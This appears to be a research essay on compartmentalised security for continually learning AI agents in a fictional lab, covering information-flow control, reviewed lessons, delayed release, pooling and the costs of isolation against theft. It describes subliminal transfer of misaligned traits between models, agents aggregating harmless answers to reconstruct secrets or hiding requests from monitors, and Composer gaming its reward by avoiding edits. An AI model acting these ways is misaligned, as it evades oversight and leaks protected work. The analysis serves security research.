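Suppose the fictional lab's compartments are all at one level. A recipe agent has the set {recipe}, Dr. Chen's agent has {data curation}, and the common model's set is empty. The empty set is a subset of every other set, so every agent can use the common model. But the common model's set doesn't contain "recipe", so the recipe agent can't add anything to the model.

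Even this one-way arrangement has a small leak. The people who maintain the common model want bug reports, and a report that the model keeps failing on a certain kind of schedule reveals what the recipe team is trying. The US Naval Research Laboratory faced a similar problem with the Pump, a device that passes data from less secret systems to more secret ones. The sender needs acknowledgements, which could carry secrets back. The Pump limits this by buffering data and randomising the timing of the acknowledgements. An AI lab could likewise collect bug reports for a month and send them in a standard form.

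To share anything more, the lab has to deliberately break the rule against writing information to a lower level. Bell allows exemptions for "trusted" programs, but only after someone has shown that they won't mix information from different levels. Nobody can yet show this for a language model trained on the recipe logs.

McLean (1987) used an imaginary computer, System Z, to show how much depends on these exceptions. System Z obeys both rules but lets any user ask the administrator to declassify any file temporarily. Users without clearance can then read everything without anyone breaking a rule. The fictional lab could also follow Bell and LaPadula's rules exactly and still leak the recipe through careless releases.

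### Have researchers applied these rules to training?

The closest work is by Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*. They adapted a stricter idea from the 1980s called non-interference, under which secret activity has no effect on anything an uncleared user can see. Let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical in every domain the user may access. For any query x and access policy a, the models trained on them must satisfy:

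M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

M is the model's full distribution over possible outputs. In the fictional lab, Dr. Chen's assistant must behave exactly as it would if the recipe logs had never existed. Differential privacy only limits how much the logs could change its behaviour.

Tiwari and colleagues met this standard by training one expert per domain. For each user, they used only the experts open to that user and chose between them without any information from closed domains. They tested the design on the older models GPT-2 and OPT, with online forums and code repositories standing in for security domains. The design improved predictions by 38% on text and 44% to 62% on code compared with using only public data, and it added at most 1.9% to the running time when the experts ran in parallel.

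*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) enforces something like the ban on "writing down" within a single set of weights. A secret key rearranges about 5% of the weights to produce a private version of the model. Private training changes only those weights, and a penalty keeps the public version's answers close to the originals. A model with 180 million parameters memorised all 400 invented biographies in its private version and recalled none of them in its public one.

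A developer has to build this design in from the start of pretraining, and the largest model tested had only 650 million parameters. The design extends to several tiers, but these form a hierarchy, whereas the lab's compartments are all at the same level. The secrets are still in weights that everybody holds, so a stolen key exposes them.

*DOMBA* comes closer to sharing skill without sharing secrets. It divides the access levels into two groups, trains a submodel on each, and combines their predictions with an average that stays close to the lower probability. If the submodel trained on the recipe logs gives 0.0003 a 90% chance of being the next number in a script, and the other gives it 1%, the combined model will rarely write it. Both submodels can lay out a training script, so the combined model can too. The method fails if both submodels have learned the secret, so compartments with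 secrets in common must go in the same group.

These methods control who benefits from secret data, but the lab still has to decide which lessons to release to everyone.

### Dr. Chen's question, asked by an agent

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one such release in detail, in which Dr. Chen asks how the recipe depends on the data. With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1 she can still read all of it, but from level 2 up she gets only a summary.

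At level 3, the recipe compartment has the codeword ALPINE and the data curation compartment has the codeword SUMMIT. ALPINE's owner authorises the transfer, and the monitoring system raises an alert because it is the first from ALPINE to SUMMIT. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer. Dr. Chen's copy carries a unique hidden mark, and the documents she bases on it carry the same restrictions as the copy.

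At level 5 she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who can't see technical content. Two researchers write the summary, and a security officer reviews it before it leaves the building.

Suppose an agent asks instead of Dr. Chen. At level 1 it could read the whole repository in minutes and, if it keeps learning, train on it that night. At level 2 the safeguard is a manager's judgement, which works for a researcher who asks one question a month, but an agent might ask how the recipe performs on fifty different data mixtures. Each answer would be harmless, but together they could show how the recipe works.

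Level 3 offers better protection because it includes monitoring for unusual patterns of requests across compartments. But hundreds of agents making exploratory requests would produce such patterns every day, and an intruder's requests could go unnoticed among them. The lab would probably need to limit the total number of answers that each compartment's agents can request.

If the agent trains on the summary, its adapter should inherit the level 4 restrictions, and nobody should merge that adapter into the common model without ALPINE's approval. A simpler option is to have the agent read the summary and make its decision about the data in one session, then delete the session, although a lab can't delete Dr. Chen's memory in the same way.

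An agent could also write the summary, but *Contextual Candour* (2026) points out that this is harder than ordinary access control, because the model has to reason over sensitive material and then reveal only part of it. Real documents also mix several types of information, so a label on the whole file doesn't show which sentences are safe to reveal.

### Releasing reviewed lessons

Under the most direct release rule, agents propose lessons and cleared reviewers decide which ones enter the common model. A recipe agent might propose "save the optimiser's state before changing the batch size", which would help every team that trains models. The reviewer would approve this lesson but reject one that revealed the new learning schedule.

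If each of eight compartments has 300 agents and each agent proposes one lesson a day, the lab has 2,400 lessons to review daily. At five minutes each, this takes 200 hours, or 25 full-time reviewers, and 50 if two people must approve every lesson. The reviewers also need to know the secrets well enough to recognise them when they are disguised, so the lab would have to take experienced researchers off their own work.

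The Pentagon has a similar problem and is testing AI to help with it. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), the department has hundreds of officials who can classify information and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. In October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system that would automate classification. If the trial succeeds, the system will eventually become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now.

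Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation could correct some human mislabelling but could also make misclassification happen faster. He also warned that an adversary can work out a secret from several pieces of declassified information. This is a serious problem for reviewed lessons. A warning against one learning schedule reveals little, but fifty such warnings might leave only one sensible schedule, and a model trained on all fifty is well placed to find it. Reviewers should therefore compare each new lesson with everything already released. Bell and LaPadula's rules allow this, since anyone may read common material.

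An AI reviewer could make that comparison much faster than a person. But it would need access to the compartment's secrets, so it should run inside the compartment, and its output would need checking too.

### Subliminal learning

Even a perfect reader could approve a lesson that carries something unwanted. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a fresh copy of the same original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned behaviour also passed through numbers, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

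The main condition is that the teacher and student share a base model or have very closely matched ones. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano affected other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen model. The team proved, for an idealised case, that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The student also has to train on the data. The preference didn't transfer when the team put the number lists into a model's context instead.

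The fictional lab meets the main condition by design, because all eight compartments start from one base model. If a recipe agent writes thousands of lessons and the common model trains on them, the common model could become slightly more like that agent, including in ways unrelated to the lessons.

It is unclear whether a learning schedule could pass this way. The experiments with language models transferred preferences and behaviour, not particular facts. In another experiment, a small image network learned to recognise handwritten digits with more than 50% accuracy by imitating a teacher's unrelated outputs on random noise, without ever seeing a digit in training. So a skill can transfer, at least in a toy case, and it is worth testing whether a research skill can too. The more immediate worry is that a hidden flaw in the recipe agent's behaviour could transfer.

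Later work suggests the effect is fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

The lab can therefore take some easy precautions. A cleared person can rewrite each lesson, or a model with a different base can do it inside the compartment. The lab can also put approved lessons in a common memory that agents read, instead of training the common model on them. Written lessons are safer than a shared adapter trained on masked logs, like the fallback adapter in Shaaban and Elmahallawy's system, because a reviewer can read a lesson but not an adapter's weights.

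### Practising on tasks that contain no secrets

The lab could instead ban all releases from compartments and train the common model on separate practice tasks. Agents would fix bugs in open-source software, reproduce published papers, and debug training runs that the lab broke on purpose. The common model would get better at research without learning from any compartment's work.

Of the three release rules that change the common model, only this one can meet Tiwari and colleagues' standard, because the common model would be the same whatever was in the recipe logs. Qin and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that it would also help, since two models gained about as much from lessons on unrelated tasks as from relevant ones. The lab would still lose lessons that come only from its own projects, including the better learning schedule, and its agents might repeat another compartment's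 mistakes.

Secrets can get into the common model through the people and models that create its practice tasks. If an engineer from the recipe team writes an exercise on learning schedules and scores answers by how close they come to the secret schedule, the common model will learn the secret through its rewards. A secret could also leak less directly if the lab assigns thousands of exercises on an obscure technique because one compartment has found that it works. If an agent with the recipe adapter writes the example solutions, subliminal learning becomes possible too.

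The checker's main job is to trace where each task came from, who chose it, and which model wrote the solution. This is much easier than deciding whether a sentence gives away a secret, and people without clearance for any compartment can do most of it. The checker should reject anything a compartment's agent wrote, however harmless it looks.

### Waiting until a secret loses its value

The lab can share real discoveries after a delay, as armed forces already do with plans. According to *Multilevel Security*, US planners prepare troop movements at a high classification, then send parts of the plan to lower levels as orders when the time comes. A guard program examines each record before release.

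How long the lab should wait depends on when the recipe team's 5% saving loses most of its secrecy value, which happens when competitors find it themselves or stop using that kind of training. If computing needs keep halving every eight months, the field as a whole saves 5% about every 18 days. The team's saving would still be useful to a competitor after 18 days, because the competitor could add it to its own improvements.

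Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that outsiders discover the schedule. The chance that it is still secret would be 54% after one year and 29% after two. A fixed delay is therefore a crude rule, and the lab should instead wait for an event, such as a competitor publishing the same idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest tighter compartments for techniques with an unusually long shelf life, which may never be suitable for release.

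Old logs can contain current secrets. A run from March might use a retired schedule and a data filter the lab still relies on. Someone has to review the logs by content as well as date, and that person needs to know both the compartment's work and what competitors have published. If the lab waits before sharing the logs, a reviewer's mistake usually matters less, because more of the material is already public. But during the delay, other compartments may repeat the 41 runs it took to find the schedule.

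Releasing an old secret changes its label, which raises McLean's problem with System Z again. One proposed fix was the tranquility principle, which forbids changing the security level of anything in use. McLean thought a model that allowed no exceptions to this would be too restrictive. The usual compromise lets labels change only in ways that don't violate a defined policy. The fictional lab should therefore write down its conditions for release before anyone has a particular secret they want to share.

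Delay also fits Dorovatas and colleagues' proposal to update the core model rarely, with the aim of improving general ability without inducing "pure memorization". The lab could save its releases for the next base model, but it should be careful because every adapter would then inherit any mistake.

### Pooling compartments with the same clearance

If exactly the same people have clearance for the recipe and architecture compartments, the lab can train one adapter on both without revealing anything new to anyone or adding anything to the common model. In Bell's notation, the adapter's category set is {recipe, architecture}, so only someone cleared for both can use it.

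Pooling closely related teams could help considerably, since their agents can share discoveries as well as general habits. If the lab combined its eight compartments into four equal pairs, the error rate in the rough model of lost experience would be 1.52 times the fully pooled rate, compared with 1.87 times for eight separate learners. Both figures assume that b is 0.3 and that outside experience is as useful as an agent's own. Pairs that work on similar problems would recover more of the loss than pairs chosen at random.

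Two compartments should count as having "the same clearance" only if the same people are cleared for both. Two researchers can pass equally strict background checks and still be cleared for different projects. If the lab pools compartments because their staff are equally trustworthy, it abandons need-to-know.

An administrator can do most of the checking by comparing two authorisation lists, without reading any logs. But the lists will diverge as people join and leave. If a new employee is cleared only for the recipe, the lab must either keep a recipe-only adapter for them or withhold the pooled one. The lab should therefore keep training the separate adapters as well, which also lets it end the arrangement.

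Pooling increases the damage from a break-in, because one stolen adapter contains two compartments' secrets. RAND's level 5 rule leaves some room for pooling, since it lets staff work in a "tightly related set" of top compartments. But a lab could interpret "related" loosely enough to include all eight compartments.

### Training on classified data

Armed forces are starting to face the same choice. In 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train models on classified data. The public evidence for the plan is still press coverage, not an official document. According to The Decoder, models had until then been allowed to read classified data but not to learn from it, much as an agent might read the recipe team's notes in one session without an adapter being trained on them.

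Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* explains that the companies would train separate versions of their models for military use. This resembles the fictional lab's one-way arrangement, since a commercial model would go in and what it learned from classified data would stay inside. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* repeats the warning that surveillance reports and other sensitive intelligence could become embedded in the models.

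A separate military version would keep these secrets from the public, but it wouldn't by itself keep one military project's secrets from another. If it were trained on intelligence from every programme, it would still be a shared model, so the Pentagon would need separate adapters or something similar inside it.

The Pentagon has one protection that the fictional lab lacks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes how, after a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon is replacing Anthropic's models on classified systems with those of several other companies. Models from different companies usually have different base models, so hidden traits should be less likely to pass between them.

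The Pentagon plans to test how well the models do with unclassified data before it gives them anything secret. Military intelligence is only an analogy for AI research, but a lab could copy this step. The fictional lab could fill a ninth compartment with invented discoveries, run its release process on that compartment for a month, and then try to extract the discoveries from the common model.

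## Why might competition push labs towards one shared model?

A lab that reviews every lesson, or waits for its secrets to lose their value, learns more slowly than a rival that trains one model on everything. If the rival pulls ahead, the careful lab will feel pressure to drop its compartments, even if its security staff object.

### The argument for pooling

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has made much of the public case for pooling. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he argues that written notes can't replace learning in the weights. He imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each one plays for one session, writes notes for the next and leaves. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first try, because the skill has to build up in one brain. Patel expects many workplace skills to be like this.

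If he's right, memory shards won't be enough, and labs will have to put experience into weights. Unlike the students, copies of a model can also combine what they have learned. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Patel pictures a company run by one central AI. It sends out specialised copies of itself, then uses summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its own weights to absorb what they learned. He expects the copies to have much more factual knowledge in common than their jobs require, because storing it takes so few resources. Such a company would have no need-to-know restrictions. Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how these firms will work.

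The argument about competition describes a feedback loop in which the company with the best model attracts the most demanding work, learns more from it, and so improves faster than its rivals. Patel expects companies to subsidise customers who let the model train on their sessions, and perhaps to refuse their best models to customers who don't. He also expects companies to release models earlier. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, Anthropic would have missed four months of lessons from customers.

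These predictions are about customers, so they are only an analogy for research inside a lab. The closest equivalent to a late release there is when a discovery, such as the recipe team's learning schedule, takes four months to reach the other compartments.

Some industry leaders also think continual learning will be decisive. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) borrows the phrase "game set match" from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to describe what would happen if one company suddenly solved it completely. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. These remarks suggest that companies will race to build models that learn, but they don't address security compartments or imply that companies will necessarily pool every secret to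 build such models.

### What Cursor gains from pooling

Cursor's Composer is the closest working example of the loop. Cursor can retrain it on users' reactions about every five hours. In the live comparison, its response time also fell by 10.3%.

According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor wants feedback quickly because feedback works best when it comes from the same version of the model that will train on it. Cursor also needs large batches because the signal is noisy. Splitting the feedback between compartments would therefore slow learning. If the fictional lab's shared model collected enough feedback for an update every five hours, a compartment with an eighth of the work would need 40 hours. If the compartment updated every five hours anyway, the random error in its signal would be about 2.8 times as large (the square root of eight).

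Experiments may give a clearer signal than users do, since a training run has a measurable result. But they take longer, so a small compartment could still wait weeks for enough results to learn from.

Pooling has a drawback in Cursor's case too. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say its editing rate would have fallen steeply if they hadn't noticed and changed the reward. A problem like this in a shared model affects every user until a single correction fixes it for all of them.

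Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same open model as Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. It describes the new version as a substantial improvement, so the gain must have come from Cursor's own training. The company credits more training, harder tasks and new learning methods, so it is impossible to tell how much user feedback contributed. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, but only Cursor has its data and the knowledge of how to train on it, so a thief would want both.

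Research labs may already give internal tools wide access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security practitioners at frontier AI companies are increasingly concerned about leaks through coding assistants and research automation systems. However, a tool can search a company's code without having been trained on it.

### How much is a month worth?

A delay of a few weeks matters more when AI is improving quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, which found that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. The earlier pace was every seven. If a lab is t months behind on the newer trend, the tasks its agents can handle are shorter by this factor:

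relative task length = 2^(−t/4)

A lab 0.6 months behind its rival would have agents that handle tasks about 10% shorter than the rival's agents can. At six months behind, the tasks would be about 65% shorter.

AI systems are also taking over more of the judgement in research. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude chose what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. An agent that chooses the experiments has more use for lessons from other teams than one that only writes the code, so as agents improve, labs lose more by isolating them.

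For now, there is a limit to how much isolation can slow a lab's research just by making its agents less useful. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. Suppose AI assistance makes a lab's research 1.9 times as fast, and isolation takes away a tenth of that gain. The research would then be 1.81 times as fast, a slowdown of just under 5%. The tenth is a guess, and the speed-up may well have grown since August.

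Human work further limits how much isolation slows a project. According to The Decoder, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If agents account for 60% of the time a project takes, and isolation makes their part take 5% longer, the whole project takes only 3% longer. But compartments can also make the bottleneck worse. Only people cleared for the recipe can review the recipe team's code, so idle reviewers in other compartments can't help with a backlog.

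### Why the advantage might not last

Patel doesn't expect the first company with continual learning to pull far ahead of the others. In December 2025 he predicted that the technology would arrive gradually, with human-level learning on the job taking another five to ten years. Competitors would see each new feature, work out how to build it and copy it. He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new.

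Diminishing returns are less reassuring for an AI lab than for a consulting firm. Consultants see many versions of the same problems, but researchers look for things nobody has found, so the millionth experiment could be the important one. But agents in published tests have gained much less from unrelated work than from closely related work, and a lab can share what its models learn between related teams without pooling everything.

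Patel's other reason is that people expected user engagement and synthetic data to give one company a lasting lead, but competition got fiercer instead. He suspects that staff poaching, rumours or reverse engineering has kept the leading companies level.

That explanation gives a lab a competitive reason to keep its compartments, although Patel doesn't draw this conclusion. If rivals stay close because research leaks through poaching and rumours, a lab that leaks less could stay ahead even while working a little more slowly. Pooling everything might speed up competitors' research as well as the lab's own.

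In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects intellectual property to be a company's remaining advantage once any company can copy skilled workers at will. General Motors could hire or reproduce Tesla's engineers, but it couldn't get Tesla's self-driving model or driving data without stealing them. The central model that makes his imagined company so efficient would therefore also be the thing most worth stealing from it.

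### What strict security does to productivity

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say at which level productivity starts to suffer, but they don't estimate the loss as a percentage. Levels 1 and 2 impose little burden. The burden is noticeable at level 3, though defence contractors and other regulated companies already work under similar constraints. Levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation works. At level 5, staff might have to live on site, and the rules allow no exceptions even when a critical system is down.

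The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about these measures, mostly over whether the protection justified the cost. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive. The RAND team expects security to hurt productivity more when it protects research secrets than when it protects model weights, because a lab can lock weights in a few servers but has to restrict conversations and documents to protect an idea.

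Strict security can also drive researchers away. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers who were told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's work on both weights and insights, replied that the highest level of weight security would affect only the small groups working directly on frontier models. More people than that usually need access to research secrets, so his reply only partly addresses the concern when labs are protecting those secrets.

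Isolation can lead human researchers to resign or turn down a job, but it doesn't have that effect on agents. The lab still loses whatever an isolated agent would have learned from other teams. As agents take over more of the research, the main drawback of compartments should shift from unhappy staff to lost learning.

### What has changed since 2024

In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for much tighter security at AI labs. He accepted that security measures that slowed a lab by 10% might hurt it against its American competitors. But he thought the United States would do better if every lab accepted the slowdown, because keeping a lead at 90% speed is better than having everything stolen. He called this a tragedy of the commons, in which each lab's private interest leads to a result that is bad for all of them.

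The incentive problem remains, but labs' leads look shorter than Aschenbrenner expected. He thought American labs would be years ahead by default if they could keep their secrets, and that open models would fall far behind. By the end of 2025, Patel described three leading companies that swapped places every month or so, with others not far behind. In 2026 Cursor, an American company, based its flagship model on a Chinese one that anyone could download. With a shorter lead, a lab has less to lose from theft, but a 10% slowdown still delays it by as many months as before.

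The other change is who knows the secrets. Aschenbrenner complained that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, and guessed that only dozens needed the details of any given breakthrough. His remedies included vetting those people, separating them and watching them closely, none of which limits what a shared learner knows. But he worried most about an adversary stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just as AI began to improve itself rapidly. That theft would be even worse if the researcher had learned from every compartment.

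### When does isolation pay for itself?

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what the decision depends on. Let s be the share of research speed a lab loses through isolation, L the lead in months that a theft would erase, and Δp the amount by which isolation reduces the yearly chance of theft. Isolation pays when:

Δp × L > 12 × s

If isolation slows the lab by 5%, it costs 0.6 months of progress a year. If a theft would erase a six-month lead, isolation has to cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points, for example from 30% to below 20%. The table gives the reduction needed in other cases, in percentage points:

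| Slowdown | Cost per year | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 months | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown is well worth accepting if a lab is a year ahead and theft is nearly certain without better security. For a lab only three months ahead, it isn't worth accepting unless isolation prevents a very large number of thefts.

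Separate learners alone probably wouldn't reduce a lab's yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points. The experts in the RAND study were most concerned about intelligence gathered from people, including through bribery, planted job candidates and careless conversations. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. A separate adapter for each compartment doesn't stop a researcher from describing the learning schedule to someone outside the lab. And if the lab's yearly chance of theft is only 8%, no measure can reduce it by ten points.

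However, this version of the calculation understates the benefit of compartments because it assumes that every theft erases the whole lead. Suppose the yearly chance of a break-in is 20% with or without isolation. With a shared learner, the expected loss is 20% of six months, or 1.2 months. If a thief who breaks into one compartment erases only a quarter of the lead, the expected loss falls to 0.3 months. Isolation then saves 0.9 months, more than the 0.6 months lost by isolating, even though break-ins are no less likely. Eight compartments also give thieves more targets, but in this example isolation would still be worthwhile until the chance of a break-in with isolation reached 40%.

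The hardest number to estimate is the size of the lead that a theft would erase. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to measure the damage from particular thefts. They point out that a stolen training recipe is worth little to someone without the computers, data and engineers to use it, although that person could sell it to someone who has them.

### If the gains from sharing compound

The calculation so far assumes that isolation costs the same 5% every year. Patel's feedback loop implies something worse, because this year's lessons help a model learn more next year. Suppose that each year of isolation leaves the lab another 5% behind the speed it would have had with a shared learner. Its relative speed after n years is:

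relative speed = 0.95ⁿ

| Year | Relative speed | Progress lost that year | Cut in theft risk needed (6-month lead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 0.60 months | 10 points |
| 2 | 90.3% | 1.17 months | 20 points |
| 3 | 85.7% | 1.71 months | 29 points |

Over three years the lab loses about 3.5 months of progress, compared with 1.8 if the yearly loss stays constant. A lab that expected strong compounding would be tempted to move to one shared model early. But if Patel is right about diminishing returns, the yearly loss would level off or shrink as each compartment gathered enough experience of its own.

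The damage from theft can also grow, since a thief can keep reusing a stolen technique, and a stolen research model could help find more. A lab that treats the losses from isolation as compounding should treat the losses from theft the same way, or it will always find a reason to pool its research in one model.

### Harm to others and government rules

A lab deciding for itself counts only its own losses. If a stolen secret would also help someone build dangerous systems, other people bear part of the cost. Let H be that harm, expressed in months of the lab's lead so that the two can be added together:

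Δp × (L + H) > 12 × s

Suppose isolation slows research by 5%, and a theft would erase the lab's six-month lead and do others harm equivalent to another six months. Isolation is then worthwhile for society if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 5 percentage points, but a lab that counts only its own loss would require more than 10. If the reduction is 7 points, the lab will choose the shared model even though society would be better off with isolation.

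H could also be negative. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether the wider spread of general AI improvements is good or bad for society. A cheaper way to train medical models might do more good if many people could use it. If the benefit to others were worth three months of the lab's lead, isolation would have to cut the risk by more than 20 points to be worthwhile for everyone.

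Where theft endangers others, a rule that applied to every American lab would considerably weaken the competitive argument. If the rule slowed them all by 5%, none would fall behind another. They could still lose ground to foreign labs, which is why Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the United States having a lead worth protecting.

The RAND team thinks labs might need help from national security agencies to reach the two highest security levels, 4 and 5, for example with vetting staff, and that secure buildings can take years to construct and approve. A lab that waits until a secret is obviously worth protecting may therefore have no quick way to isolate it, and by then its shared model will already have learned the secret.

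Other kinds of regulation could favour consolidation. Wilf-Townsend expects continual learning to create pressure for continuous monitoring, possibly of each separate version. One shared model would then be simpler to supervise than eight separate ones. Patel prefers monthly or quarterly inspections of AI companies to a single check before each release. Whether monitoring is continuous or periodic, inspectors would need access to every compartment they examined. A government that asked a lab for both strict isolation and regular inspection would need inspectors whom the lab could clear for its most valuable secrets.
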